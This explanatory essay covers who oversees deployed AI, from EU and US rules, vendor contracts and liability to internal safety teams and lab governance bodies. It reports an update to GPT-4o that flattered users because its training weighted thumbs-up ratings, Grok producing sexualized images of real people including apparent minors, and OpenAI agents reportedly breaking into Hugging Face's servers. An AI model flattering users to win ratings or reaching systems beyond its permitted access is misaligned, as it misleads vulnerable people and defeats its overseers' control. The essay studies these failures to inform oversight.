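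| Article 72: monitoring after sale | Vendor | August 2, 2026 |
| Article 73: reporting serious incidents | Vendor | August 2, 2026 |

On paper, then, the vendor's duties already apply and the deployer's don't. But the vendor's duties probably cover few systems so far, because the EU also postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk. The Act also mostly exempts systems already on the market when those rules start to apply, unless the vendor significantly changes their design.

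The Omnibus also made the monitoring duty less specific. The European Commission was going to issue a binding template for vendors' monitoring plans, but under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) it will issue guidance instead. The guidance is due by September 2, 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules apply. Technical standards are also late. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, has been published and the rest are still in development.

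Under another change, a vendor that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model will usually report incidents to the EU's AI Office instead of a national authority. A separate company that uses the system stays under national supervision. The AI Office has to pass the vendor's report on promptly, but for a few days each authority may have only one company's account of the incident.

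A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the vendor's duties under the Act. A hospital that retrains a model on its own patients' data, as Epic now recommends, would therefore want the vendor to confirm in writing that the original approval covers the retraining.

### American rules for medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. In 2022 Congress allowed it to approve certain changes to a device in advance. The vendor submits a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes the planned changes, their risks and how the vendor will test each one. For example, the vendor of a model that finds strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it for a new brand of scanner, provided it still finds at least 90% of the strokes in a fixed set of test images. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the vendor can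 make that change without a new application, but the plan would not cover extending the model to children.

This suits models that need frequent updates, and it makes the vendor set a standard before seeing the results. But although the FDA approves the plan, nobody has to show that the updated model still works at a particular hospital. After a device goes on sale, the agency depends heavily on reports of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. Hospitals have to report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. These reports work reasonably well when an infusion pump delivers ten times the right dose, but badly when a sepsis model misses a case, because the patient was already ill and the chart contains no alert to investigate. In September 2025 the FDA asked for comments on how to measure AI devices' performance in real use, but the request doesn't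 require anyone to measure it.

Some software never goes through the FDA. Epic's first sepsis model spread without FDA clearance, but the agency's 2022 guidance on decision support counted software that warns of sepsis as a device. The agency issued a looser version in January 2026. STAT reported that a competing sepsis tool from Bayesian Health won clearance in 2026.

A separate federal rule covers AI that comes with certified health-record software. Since January 2025, it has required vendors to show users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply, including its purpose, the data behind it, the results of any outside tests, and how often someone checks that it still works. With this information, a hospital committee could have asked in 2018 why Epic's model used antibiotics as an input. But disclosure doesn't improve the model, and it helps only hospitals that have someone to read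 the information.

In December 2025 the federal health-IT office proposed to remove these disclosure requirements as part of a broad cut in its certification rules. Without the requirements, a hospital would have to get the same facts through its contract, which favors large hospitals with good lawyers.

### What a contract can settle

Contracts matter most where regulation is thin, as with the bank's chatbot. The bank's trouble began when the vendor installed a new version overnight, a kind of change that can cause unexpected failures. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. The share of its programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put extra formatting marks around the code. A programmer could easily delete the marks, but a customer's software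 that passed the answer straight to another program would fail.

The first useful term is *notice of updates*. With thirty days' warning, the bank could ask the new version 200 common fee questions and check the answers against its price list. *Version locking* lets the bank stay on the old version until the new one passes. Some AI vendors already offer dated versions of their models, though they eventually retire them. A locked version also keeps its faults, as happened at hospitals still running Epic's first sepsis model.

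The deployer also needs performance data from the vendor's other customers and a promise of prompt incident reports. If another bank found the fee error on Wednesday morning, a vendor required to warn its customers within a day could spare this bank eleven days of wrong answers. In return, the vendor will want the bank's own error reports, and the contract should state what the bank may share about its customers. The exit terms should let the bank leave without a penalty if the model falls below an agreed standard, and take its chat logs.

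Standard contracts often protect the vendor. The vendor may supply the model "as is", with no promise that it is accurate, or require a professional to check every output. Many contracts cap the vendor's liability at a year's fees. If a hospital pays $200,000 a year for a model and a patient's family wins $3 million, the vendor would contribute at most 7% of the sum under such a cap. An indemnity can also make the hospital pay the vendor's legal costs. According to figures from the contract-rating firm TermScout in a 2025 Stanford Law School guide, 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability, and only 17% promised to comply with all applicable laws.

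Small clinics usually have to accept such terms, and banks lost some leverage when the 2026 guidance stopped telling them to require test results from vendors.

### Who pays when a patient comes to harm

Courts have decided few cases about healthcare AI, so lawyers reason from cases about older software. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools*, found 51 US court decisions in which people blamed software for a physical injury, inside and outside healthcare. Patients who sue the vendor face particular obstacles because courts have hesitated to treat software as a product, and a patient normally has to identify a specific design flaw, which is hard with a model that even its makers can't fully explain. Suits against the doctor or the hospital are more familiar, and a patient can argue that the hospital chose the tool carelessly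 or failed to maintain it. Mello and Guha advise hospitals to bargain over liability while vendors are still eager for customers.

Having an AI tool can also make its user look more at fault for a mistake. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public to judge a made-up lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When the story involved no AI, 56% sided with the patient, compared with 73% when an AI had caught the bleed and the radiologist had overruled it. The participants weren't real jurors and heard no arguments from lawyers, but the result gives doctors a reason to follow a model they don't trust.

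European law is moving some of the risk back to vendors. EU countries have until December 9, 2026, to adopt a revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product. A manufacturer can be liable even for a defect it introduces later through an update, and a contract can't remove an injured person's right to claim. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, so it would help an injured patient but not a bank customer who paid an unexpected fee.

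### Would strong vendor duties make deployers careless?

The first argument for giving vendors heavy duties is cost. If a thorough test of the sepsis model cost $50,000, the 731 hospitals using the new version would spend about $37 million in total, and each would find many of the same faults. The vendor could find those faults once and correct them for everyone, which would help small hospitals most. The vendor also decides when to update the model, and it would probably test more carefully if it had to pay for the failures.

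The main objection is that deployers will stop paying attention. A hospital that considers the vendor responsible has less reason to look for trouble, and hospitals that buy their models already test them less than those that build their own. Trust in vendors may not be the cause, because hospitals that build models also have more data scientists. But the 60% column in the sepsis table shows how much damage neglect could do. Even an excellent vendor needs Michigan's outcome data to find the right threshold for Michigan.

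The objection counts more against relying on the vendor alone than against giving the vendor strong duties. A court or a contract can reduce what the vendor owes if the hospital ignored the vendor's instructions, so both still have something to lose. The law can also give each side the duties that only that side can perform, as the EU has tried to do. The vendor is the natural party to repair the model and warn other customers. The deployer has to compare the model's output with local outcomes and decide whether the model is good enough for the people it serves.

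The decision to switch a model off should also stay with the deployer. A vendor that switches off its own product loses revenue and admits a fault, and it can't see how much harm the product is doing on a given ward. STAT reported that some hospitals turned off Epic's sepsis alerts, which they could do without waiting for Epic to agree that the model was bad. The deployer also can't pass responsibility for the outcome to the vendor. Regulators fined the British bank TSB over a failed computer migration that a supplier had carried out.

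## Can the team that builds a model also be trusted to watch it?

If the deployer keeps the decision to switch a model off, someone inside that company has to make it. The people who work on the model every day are the obvious candidates. Suppose a shop's chatbot starts promising free delivery on a Monday morning. A reviewer in another department would have to find out whether the cause is the model, its written instructions or the price list. The engineer who edited the instructions on Friday may guess the cause at once and can restore the old instructions before lunch.

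Developers know best how much work goes into writing and releasing their code, according to Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of its book on running online services. The staff who keep a service running know more about how it performs in use. An embedded team that does both jobs has both kinds of knowledge.

Embedded teams can also cover more products than a central unit can. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) quotes a director at a large technology company who had never consulted its fairness team. He said that small teams couldn't keep auditing every product, and that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. His point about small teams is fair, but academics had repeatedly criticized the company for racial bias in its algorithms, so his confidence also shows the risk of letting teams judge their own work.

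### Where AI companies put this work

At OpenAI, platform safety teams write the rules for using its products, monitor how people use them and how the models behave, and act on violations. They pass what they learn to the company's safety researchers, according to OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, from February 2025. (A committee of the board can also delay major releases.)

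OpenAI had a separate Model Behavior team of about 14 researchers who shaped how its models talk to people. In August 2025, OpenAI told staff that this team would join Post Training, the larger group that improves models after their initial training, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT’s personality*. The Next Web reported that in July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under a new vice president of research and safety, so one executive oversees both the research and the people who check whether its results are safe.

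The social network X has safety staff who deal with illegal and abusive posts, but another of Elon Musk's companies, xAI, builds Grok, the chatbot that publicly answers users there. Gold reports in *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’* that X's safety team had little or no oversight of what Grok posted.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered people, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive plans. OpenAI withdrew it within days and published two accounts of what went wrong. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The second and much more detailed account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds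 that some testers had been uneasy before the launch.

The problem began in training. OpenAI has the model write answers, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals reflect qualities like correctness, safety and helpfulness. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI thinks this signal and other changes, including ones to memory, weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone.

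Giving user ratings more weight can make a flattering answer outscore an honest one. Suppose the main signal gives the honest answer 8 points and the flattering one 6, while user ratings give them 5 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total and user ratings for 20%, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. With the same scores but equal weights, the flattering answer wins by 7.5 to 6.5.

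OpenAI then tested the new version, which generally did well on the standard tests. The safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users, people seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who chat with each model before launch said its behavior felt slightly off.

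Accounts differ on how clear that warning was. OpenAI wrote that the testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But The Decoder, summarizing a New York Times investigation, reports that the Model Behavior team found the version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. In both accounts, some testers had misgivings and management overruled them. OpenAI said it had weighed these subjective impressions against good test results and positive signals from users, but later called the decision "the wrong call".

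The user data deserved less weight than they got. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and also used thumbs-up ratings as one of the measures in the A/B test. A model that had learned to please people would do well on this test whether or not its answers were good for them. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, four employees said that users preferred the new version and were more likely to return to it daily. Flattery could produce both results, so the fault may have looked like success, as it did to the product team at the bank with the chatbot.

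OpenAI did have a written standard against sycophancy in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher there, told Fortune (2025) that the behavior clearly went against the spec. But no launch test covered that rule, so enforcing it depended on people's judgment, and the people with the best judgment couldn't stop the release.

The withdrawal shows an embedded team at its best, acting faster than any outside monitor could have. Staff watched the new version over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that it wasn't behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults.

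But the fix addressed only the newest part of the problem. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) reports that in March, weeks before the update, OpenAI's leaders received a wave of strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no human ever had. The Decoder reports that the version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. A team that compares each release only with the last can miss a fault that both share.

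OpenAI promised to treat faults such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, try some versions on volunteers first, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. These are sensible changes, but OpenAI didn't say who would decide when testers and user data disagreed. Four months later, the Model Behavior team began reporting to the head of Post Training. The team may now be able to raise objections with the right person sooner, but it has to criticize that person's work to do so.

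A/B tests can also miss harm to a small share of users, and better judgment wouldn't fix that. OpenAI later estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. That would be seven people in a test with 10,000 users, too few to affect the average, but 350,000 people among 500 million users. The figure doesn't show that ChatGPT caused their condition, but a flattering chatbot may be dangerous for them. After OpenAI's staff measured such conversations directly, an update to GPT-5 cut the rate of unsatisfactory answers in difficult mental health conversations by 65%, by the company's estimate.

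### Grok and the edited photographs

In late December 2025, users found they could tag Grok under a photograph on X and have it "undress" the person in the picture. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children.

Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* that X's safety teams had repeatedly warned management that the tools could produce sexual images of children or celebrities. These teams also had trouble finding out which team at xAI to contact. For most of 2025, xAI's own AI safety team had two or three people. One worker said that requests to undress somebody had been common since the spring and that Grok complied with about 90% of them.

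Musk, meanwhile, was promoting a new measure called "user active seconds", which tracked how long people spent talking to Grok. According to Gold, Musk told staff at a meeting shortly before the scandal that he was unhappy with the restrictions on Grok's image generator. Around the same time, three senior safety staff announced they were leaving, though neither article establishes why. Much of this comes from anonymous sources, and xAI didn't answer either newsroom's questions. Musk said publicly that he knew of no naked images of minors from Grok and that Grok refused illegal requests.

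On January 1, an xAI employee told a user that the team was looking into tighter safeguards. The company didn't announce a block on editing real people into revealing clothing until January 14, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). Meanwhile, the scandal drew attention to Grok, and Siddiqui and colleagues cite figures showing that average daily downloads of its app from January 1 to 19 were 72% higher than in the same part of December.

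xAI had moved faster the previous spring. On May 14, 2025, Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. By the next day the company had traced this to an unauthorized change in Grok's instructions and reversed it, as Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported. The comparison is rough, because restoring a few lines of text is easier than building an image filter. Adler told CNN that such filters slow a model down, cost computing power and sometimes reject harmless requests. But xAI could have switched off photo editing while it built one. The May fault was an embarrassment that brought the company no obvious benefit, whereas the image tool was attracting users.

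OpenAI's managers misread the evidence and changed course when it became clear, whereas staff at xAI and X, by these accounts, understood the danger but lacked the power to act on it, so better tests alone wouldn't have helped. International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that such images were still on the platform despite the block. In October, the British regulator Ofcom was still deciding whether X had met its legal duties, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). An EU ban on AI tools for digitally undressing people took effect in early December, but Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, asks whether Europe needs new rules or should enforce the ones it already had.

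### Why such a team stops too late

A simple calculation shows why honest, capable people may wait too long. Suppose a company can leave a doubtful model running and gain an amount B. With probability p, the model causes harm that costs the company H. The expected loss is p × H, so stopping pays when

p > B / H

If B is $1 million and H is $20 million, the company should stop the model once the probability of harm exceeds 5%.

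Now let the team that runs the model decide. It receives a share b of the gain, through bonuses and promotions, and bears a share h of the loss. Stopping pays for the team when p × hH is greater than bB, or

p > (b / h) × (B / H)

Suppose the team gets 10% of the gain but bears only 1% of the loss, because most of the loss falls on shareholders or arrives after people have changed jobs. The team's threshold is then ten times the company's, so it keeps the model running until harm is 50% likely. The table shows what each party can expect to gain or lose if the model keeps running. The last column adds a review unit that gets none of the gain and bears 1% of the loss.

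| Probability of harm | Whole company | Team that runs the model | Review unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +$800,000 | +$98,000 | −$2,000 |
| 30% | −$5,000,000 | +$40,000 | −$60,000 |
| 60% | −$11,000,000 | −$20,000 | −$120,000 |

At 30%, the team still expects to come out ahead while the company expects to lose $5 million. The review unit is too cautious and wants to stop the model even at 1%, which would cost the company $800,000 on average. Google has seen the same conflict between developers, who write software, and operators, who keep it running. The *Introduction* to Google's book caricatures the developers' position as "We want to launch anything, any time, without hindrance" and the operators' as never wanting to change a system that works.

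Stopping too readily can also create risks. Google Cloud (2018) warned that if developers keep working during a freeze on releases, unreleased changes pile up, and a series of broken releases is almost inevitable when the freeze ends.

These numbers are only an illustration. People also care about their users and their reputations, and nobody knows p exactly. That uncertainty probably makes the problem worse, since the team that wants to continue often supplies the estimate. A partial remedy may be to lower the ratio of b to h, which determines the team's threshold. If the company held back bonuses for two years and cut them when harm was discovered, the team might bear 5% of the loss instead of 1%, and its threshold would fall from 50% to 10%.

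But better bonuses can't fix the company's incentives, because H includes only the company's losses. If users suffer another $80 million of harm that the company never pays for, the total harm is $100 million and the company should stop the model at 1%, but it would still wait for 5%.

### Working on safety inside a product company

Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Coworkers were usually friendly to the responsible AI staff and often said they wanted to help. But the staff had little authority, so they relied on persuasion. One avoided the words "ethics" and "fairness" and instead offered to help teams make a better product.

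Launch dates caused much of the trouble. Teams often asked for advice only after they had trained a model, when any serious change would mean a delay. Performance targets also contributed. One interviewee had interned at a company that made its money from users' attention, where his job was to find evidence for restricting harmful features. To persuade managers, he had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving a feature alone than by restricting it. He never saw evidence that strong while he was there. In the calculation's terms, managers wanted near certainty about p before they would give up any of B.

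Reorganizations then broke up the relationships that persuasion depended on. The same intern had three bosses in three months. Another interviewee, who had started the AI ethics work at his company, quit because he expected to have to blow the whistle on a bad launch with nothing to protect him.

The sample was small, and many of the more than 150 people the researchers approached declined, some because of confidentiality agreements, so the study can't show how common these experiences are. But McCormack and colleagues reported similar experiences in later interviews in Ireland and the UK, including bonuses that depended on getting a system certified. Ali and colleagues also heard about arrangements that worked better. Advice given at the design stage could change a product's direction without conflict, and a few companies required an early assessment that sent sensitive products to a committee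 for approval.

More recent events suggest that safety staff inside product companies still have little job security. Gold cites a November 2025 report that X had laid off half of an engineering team that worked partly on trust and safety, a month before Grok's editing tools arrived on the site. After the scandal, xAI advertised for more safety staff. But *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reported that two cofounders and at least six other researchers had left within a few weeks, and Musk then reorganized the company around four product areas. He told employees, "What matters is velocity and acceleration," according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks and spread its work across other groups. OpenAI denies this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team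 that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

Moving safety staff closer to developers can help by bringing them in at the design stage, where Ali and colleagues' interviewees had the most success. But their new boss may be the person whose launch they need to delay.

### Error budgets

Google has a way to halt releases that doesn't depend on who is more persuasive. Product managers set a target for a service, such as handling 99.9% of requests correctly, and the remaining 0.1% is its *error budget*. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) uses the example of a mobile game, which can fail 1,000 requests if it receives a million in four weeks. If it fails more, the team halts all releases except security fixes and the most urgent repairs until the game is back within its target. If a single incident uses more than a fifth of the budget, the team must investigate the cause and fix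 it.

An automatic monitoring system counts the failures, so neither the developers nor the reliability staff can skew the count. The rule also gives a team that hopes to launch a feature next month a reason to test more carefully now, because a bad release could use up the error budget and delay the launch. This brings the team's incentives closer to the company's without giving the decision to a unit that gains nothing from releases.

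Google says the rule works only if the reliability staff can stop a launch, and its *Implementing SLOs* adds that everyone with a stake in the service must accept the target beforehand. Google also lets teams loosen a target that holds up too many launches. That may be reasonable when the target was too strict, but JPMorgan's executives did much the same in January 2012 when they raised a risk limit that their traders had broken. A company can make this less likely by forbidding changes to the target while a service is over its error budget.

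The bank with the faulty chatbot could use a version of this rule. Suppose staff outside the product team check 400 randomly chosen fee answers against the price list every week, and the bank tolerates up to four mistakes per sample. If the vendor's update makes 5% of fee answers wrong, the checkers should find about 20 mistakes in the first week, before the card statements go out. Because the faulty version is already running, the rule would have to require the bank to block fee questions or restore the old version, as well as freeze new releases, even if that made the head of the product team miss the savings target.

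This method suits fees because the bank has a list of correct answers, but sycophancy is harder to count. OpenAI had no launch test for it in April 2025, so a flattering answer would not have counted against the budget, and a count based on user ratings would have recorded it as a success. Someone has to notice and define a new kind of fault before a machine can count it. At OpenAI, the testers who said the model felt off came closest to doing that.

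Some faults are also too serious for any error budget. With a budget of 0.1%, an image tool that made 3 million pictures could include 3,000 sexualized images of children and still meet its target. For faults like that, the rule has to require switching the feature off at the first confirmed case.

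## How much power do independent safety units inside AI labs have?

A rule that a feature must be switched off at the first confirmed case needs someone willing to enforce it against the people who sell the feature. The biggest AI labs have safety bodies outside their product teams that might do so. The labs describe these bodies in safety frameworks, public documents that explain how they test models for severe dangers and respond to any they find. The frameworks are fairly clear about who can hold back a new model, but much vaguer about who can withdraw one that millions of people already use.

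Independent safety units also deal mainly with extreme harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers risks such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. A chatbot that misstates a bank's fees falls far below that level, and the flattering GPT-4o update probably did too. Embedded teams therefore still handle most faults in deployed models, however strong a lab's other safety bodies are.

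### OpenAI's two safety bodies

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls the company that makes ChatGPT. Since October 2025 that company has been a public benefit corporation, which can make profits but has a public mission in its charter.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff from several departments, assesses how dangerous a model is and whether the safeguards are good enough, then makes recommendations to the company's leadership. The Preparedness Framework, an older and more detailed document that still applies, defines leadership as the chief executive or a person the chief executive chooses. Leadership appoints the group's members, makes the final decision on a release and accepts any remaining risk. The group does much the same job as a bank's model validators, but it lacks the power to restrict a model, which SR 11-7 wanted control staff to have.

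The Safety and Security Committee is more independent because it belongs to the nonprofit's board. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the committee can require safety measures, including a halt to a release, even when a model is within the company's own risk limits. The company also had to agree to a contract giving the committee an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can attend meetings of the company's board but can't be a member.

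Formally, OpenAI's chief executive can't overrule the safety committee on a release. The nonprofit's board could presumably reduce the committee's powers, but it would have to notify the attorney general first.

It is less clear whether the committee could withdraw a model already in use. Its mandate covers the "development and deployment" of models, and its right of approval, read generously, would include the decision to keep one running. But the memorandum's only specific example is halting a release, and OpenAI hasn't published the contract. In the 2026 framework, OpenAI assigns incidents to "response teams" that contain the damage and look for the cause, but it doesn't say who can order them to switch a model off. The framework refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details. Under that document, leadership makes the final decisions, though the board may reverse them.

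This vagueness matters most for what OpenAI calls harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in an election. OpenAI considers its tests for this risk exploratory and thinks monitoring after launch may work better than testing beforehand. If so, most of the protection depends on what the company does once people are using the model.

OpenAI promises to publish its safety assessments of new frontier models, and to explain material changes to the framework within 30 days. It doesn't promise to publish the advisory group's recommendations or the cases where leadership rejected them.

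### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic gives much of this work to its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's Responsible Scaling Policy and shares major decisions on powerful models with the chief executive. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took the post in 2024. Someone of that rank is much harder to ignore than JPMorgan's model reviewers were. But a chief science officer also leads the research that a Responsible Scaling Officer may have to hold back, so someone who holds both posts is closer to a model owner than to an independent internal unit.

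Anthropic once promised in its policy not to train a model unless adequate safeguards were ready. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy, replacing several fixed commitments with public goals and regular risk reports. It argued that stopping on its own would achieve little if less careful competitors carried on. That may be true, but a safety officer who relies on such a policy can lose its support when the board approves a new version.

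The Long-Term Benefit Trust is further from daily decisions. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, choose their own successors and can elect a majority of the company's board. They can't order anyone to withdraw a model, and electing directors who would replace the chief executive is a slow way to deal with one that is causing harm today. Anthropic has also disclosed that a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent.

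Google DeepMind relies on councils of its own managers and experts. The Responsibility and Safety Council reviews projects against Google's AI principles, while the AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, advises on severe risks from very capable systems. Under the lab's Frontier Safety Framework, councils like these review the plan for dealing with a model that approaches a dangerous level of ability. The framework doesn't specify what happens if a council and Google's executives disagree, so the executives presumably have the final say.

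| Body | Who appoints it | Who can overrule it | Stop authority over a released model | What the lab publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leadership | OpenAI's leadership | No; it recommends | Framework and model reports, but not the group's advice |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The nonprofit's board | Nobody in the company; the nonprofit's board could change its powers | Unclear; the explicit power is to halt releases | A yearly company report on its mission, with no set content on the committee |
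| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic's leadership, presumably | The board | Shared with the chief executive | Policy and risk reports |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Its own trustees | A large majority of shareholders can change its rules | No; it elects directors | No regular account of its decisions |
| Google DeepMind's councils | Management, presumably | Google's executives, presumably | Not specified | Framework and model reports |

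None of these safety units clearly has the authority to shut down a released model on its own. A chief executive usually does, but is also responsible for revenue.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause severe harm on a large scale. A voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to comply, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. They have to allocate four responsibilities:

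- *Oversight* of how the company manages severe risks, normally by a committee of the board or another independent body.
- *Ownership* of those risks, including the response to serious incidents, by executives who run activities such as research or product development.
- *Support and monitoring* by at least one executive who does not run those activities, such as a chief risk officer.
- *Assurance* to the board or a similar body that the arrangements work, usually from internal audit and sometimes from outsiders.

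This is the three lines model with a board committee above it. Companies may divide the work differently if that suits their structure, but a company that follows this division is presumed to have met the requirement. The code's most useful rule is that the monitoring executive shouldn't also run research or products. OpenAI's decision in July to put research and safety under one vice president doesn't fit that rule, unless another executive has the monitoring role.

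OpenAI's public framework doesn't answer this question. Its page on responsibility assigns oversight in the EU to the board of OpenAI Ireland and makes another subsidiary responsible for complying with California law. It doesn't name anyone responsible for ownership, monitoring or assurance. The document is a summary for EU purposes, so the full version may name them, but outsiders can't check.

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework, describe the internal governance that puts it into practice, and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law doesn't require an independent safety unit or give anyone stop authority. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Fortune (2026) that the law's requirements are "basically just adopt a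 voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. His group claims OpenAI failed to meet even those requirements when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in February.

SB 53 holds a company to its own framework, so a company that promises less takes on less legal risk. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups that criticized OpenAI's restructuring, points out that OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework omits some of the stronger promises in its Preparedness Framework. The omissions include a commitment to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of danger and the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for judging whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI wrote the Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU code, and it keeps the older Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. Separating the documents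 this way is reasonable, but it probably makes the stronger promises harder to enforce.

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, then argued in August 2026 that the law should go further. One expert told Fortune (2026) that tougher rules might also help the company by holding back its competitors.

SB 53 also protects staff who work on critical safety risks from punishment if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the state attorney general, a federal authority or the right people inside the company. Large developers must have an anonymous channel for such reports and regularly inform their directors about them. The law doesn't protect reports to outside evaluators, such as a nonprofit that knows how to test the model.

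New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, also requires a published framework with internal governance practices, and it shortens the deadline for reporting safety incidents to 72 hours. It has no whistleblower section, so AI staff in New York must rely on the state's general labor law, which mainly covers reports to supervisors and public bodies.

### OpenAI's promises to two attorneys general

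OpenAI made its most specific governance commitments in negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities. In October 2025, both agreed not to block the company's restructuring in return for these commitments. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, said in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) that the deal envisioned a "pretty active role" for the safety committee.

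Under one promise, the company's directors may consider only the mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, and not shareholders' earnings, when they decide on safety and security. This rule goes further than the bank guidance, which called for objective reviewers but not for directors to disregard profit. It is also very hard to check, because a director who votes to launch a risky model for the money casts the same vote as one who sincerely believes the launch serves humanity.

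Under another promise, the nonprofit had a year to have at least two directors, including Kolter, who don't sit on the company's board, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Without them, the board supervising the company would have almost the same members as the company's own board.

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain assessed twenty of the commitments. The groups rated five as kept and presumed that OpenAI was keeping another eight because they knew of nothing to the contrary. They considered three potentially broken, and the other four partly kept, uncertain or not yet due. The groups are campaigners with a position to defend, but their ratings look restrained. The many presumptions show that, eleven months after the deal, outsiders could confirm only a quarter of these commitments as kept.

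About a month before the deadline, Kolter was still the only director serving solely on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI had added David Vélez and Robin Vince as directors in July, but they joined both boards, and each runs a company that is a large OpenAI customer. A director whose company is a customer may well want the product to be safe, but also has business reasons to want the next model on time. The separate board was supposed to avoid that sort of tie.

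The critics also found no public sign that the safety committee has its own staff. Its members serve part-time, like the doctors on a hospital AI committee, and a part-time director can't read thousands of test results. Without its own analysts, the committee probably learns about a model mostly from the people who want to release it. The same dependence weakens a bank's second line. The memorandum entitles the nonprofit to the company's staff and technology free of charge, and the nonprofit's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. The board could therefore get analysts for the committee, and it is partly responsible if the committee has none.

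That board may not see the job this way. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in May 2026 that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety researchers, so the remark may not describe the committee's role. Not For Private Gain still sees a gap between how OpenAI's leaders think of the nonprofit and what they promised the attorneys general.

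The groups have a stronger complaint about timing. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced preliminary evidence that the company's upcoming model Astra might be dangerous enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" threshold. The Preparedness Framework contained no safeguards for that level, because OpenAI had planned to write them before any model got there. It therefore had to choose them with a valuable model waiting. It is much easier for a safety unit to enforce a rule that everyone accepted a year earlier than to argue for a new one while a launch is on hold.

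### The dismissals

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff members, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of the AI platform Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator OpenAI brought in to examine the incident.

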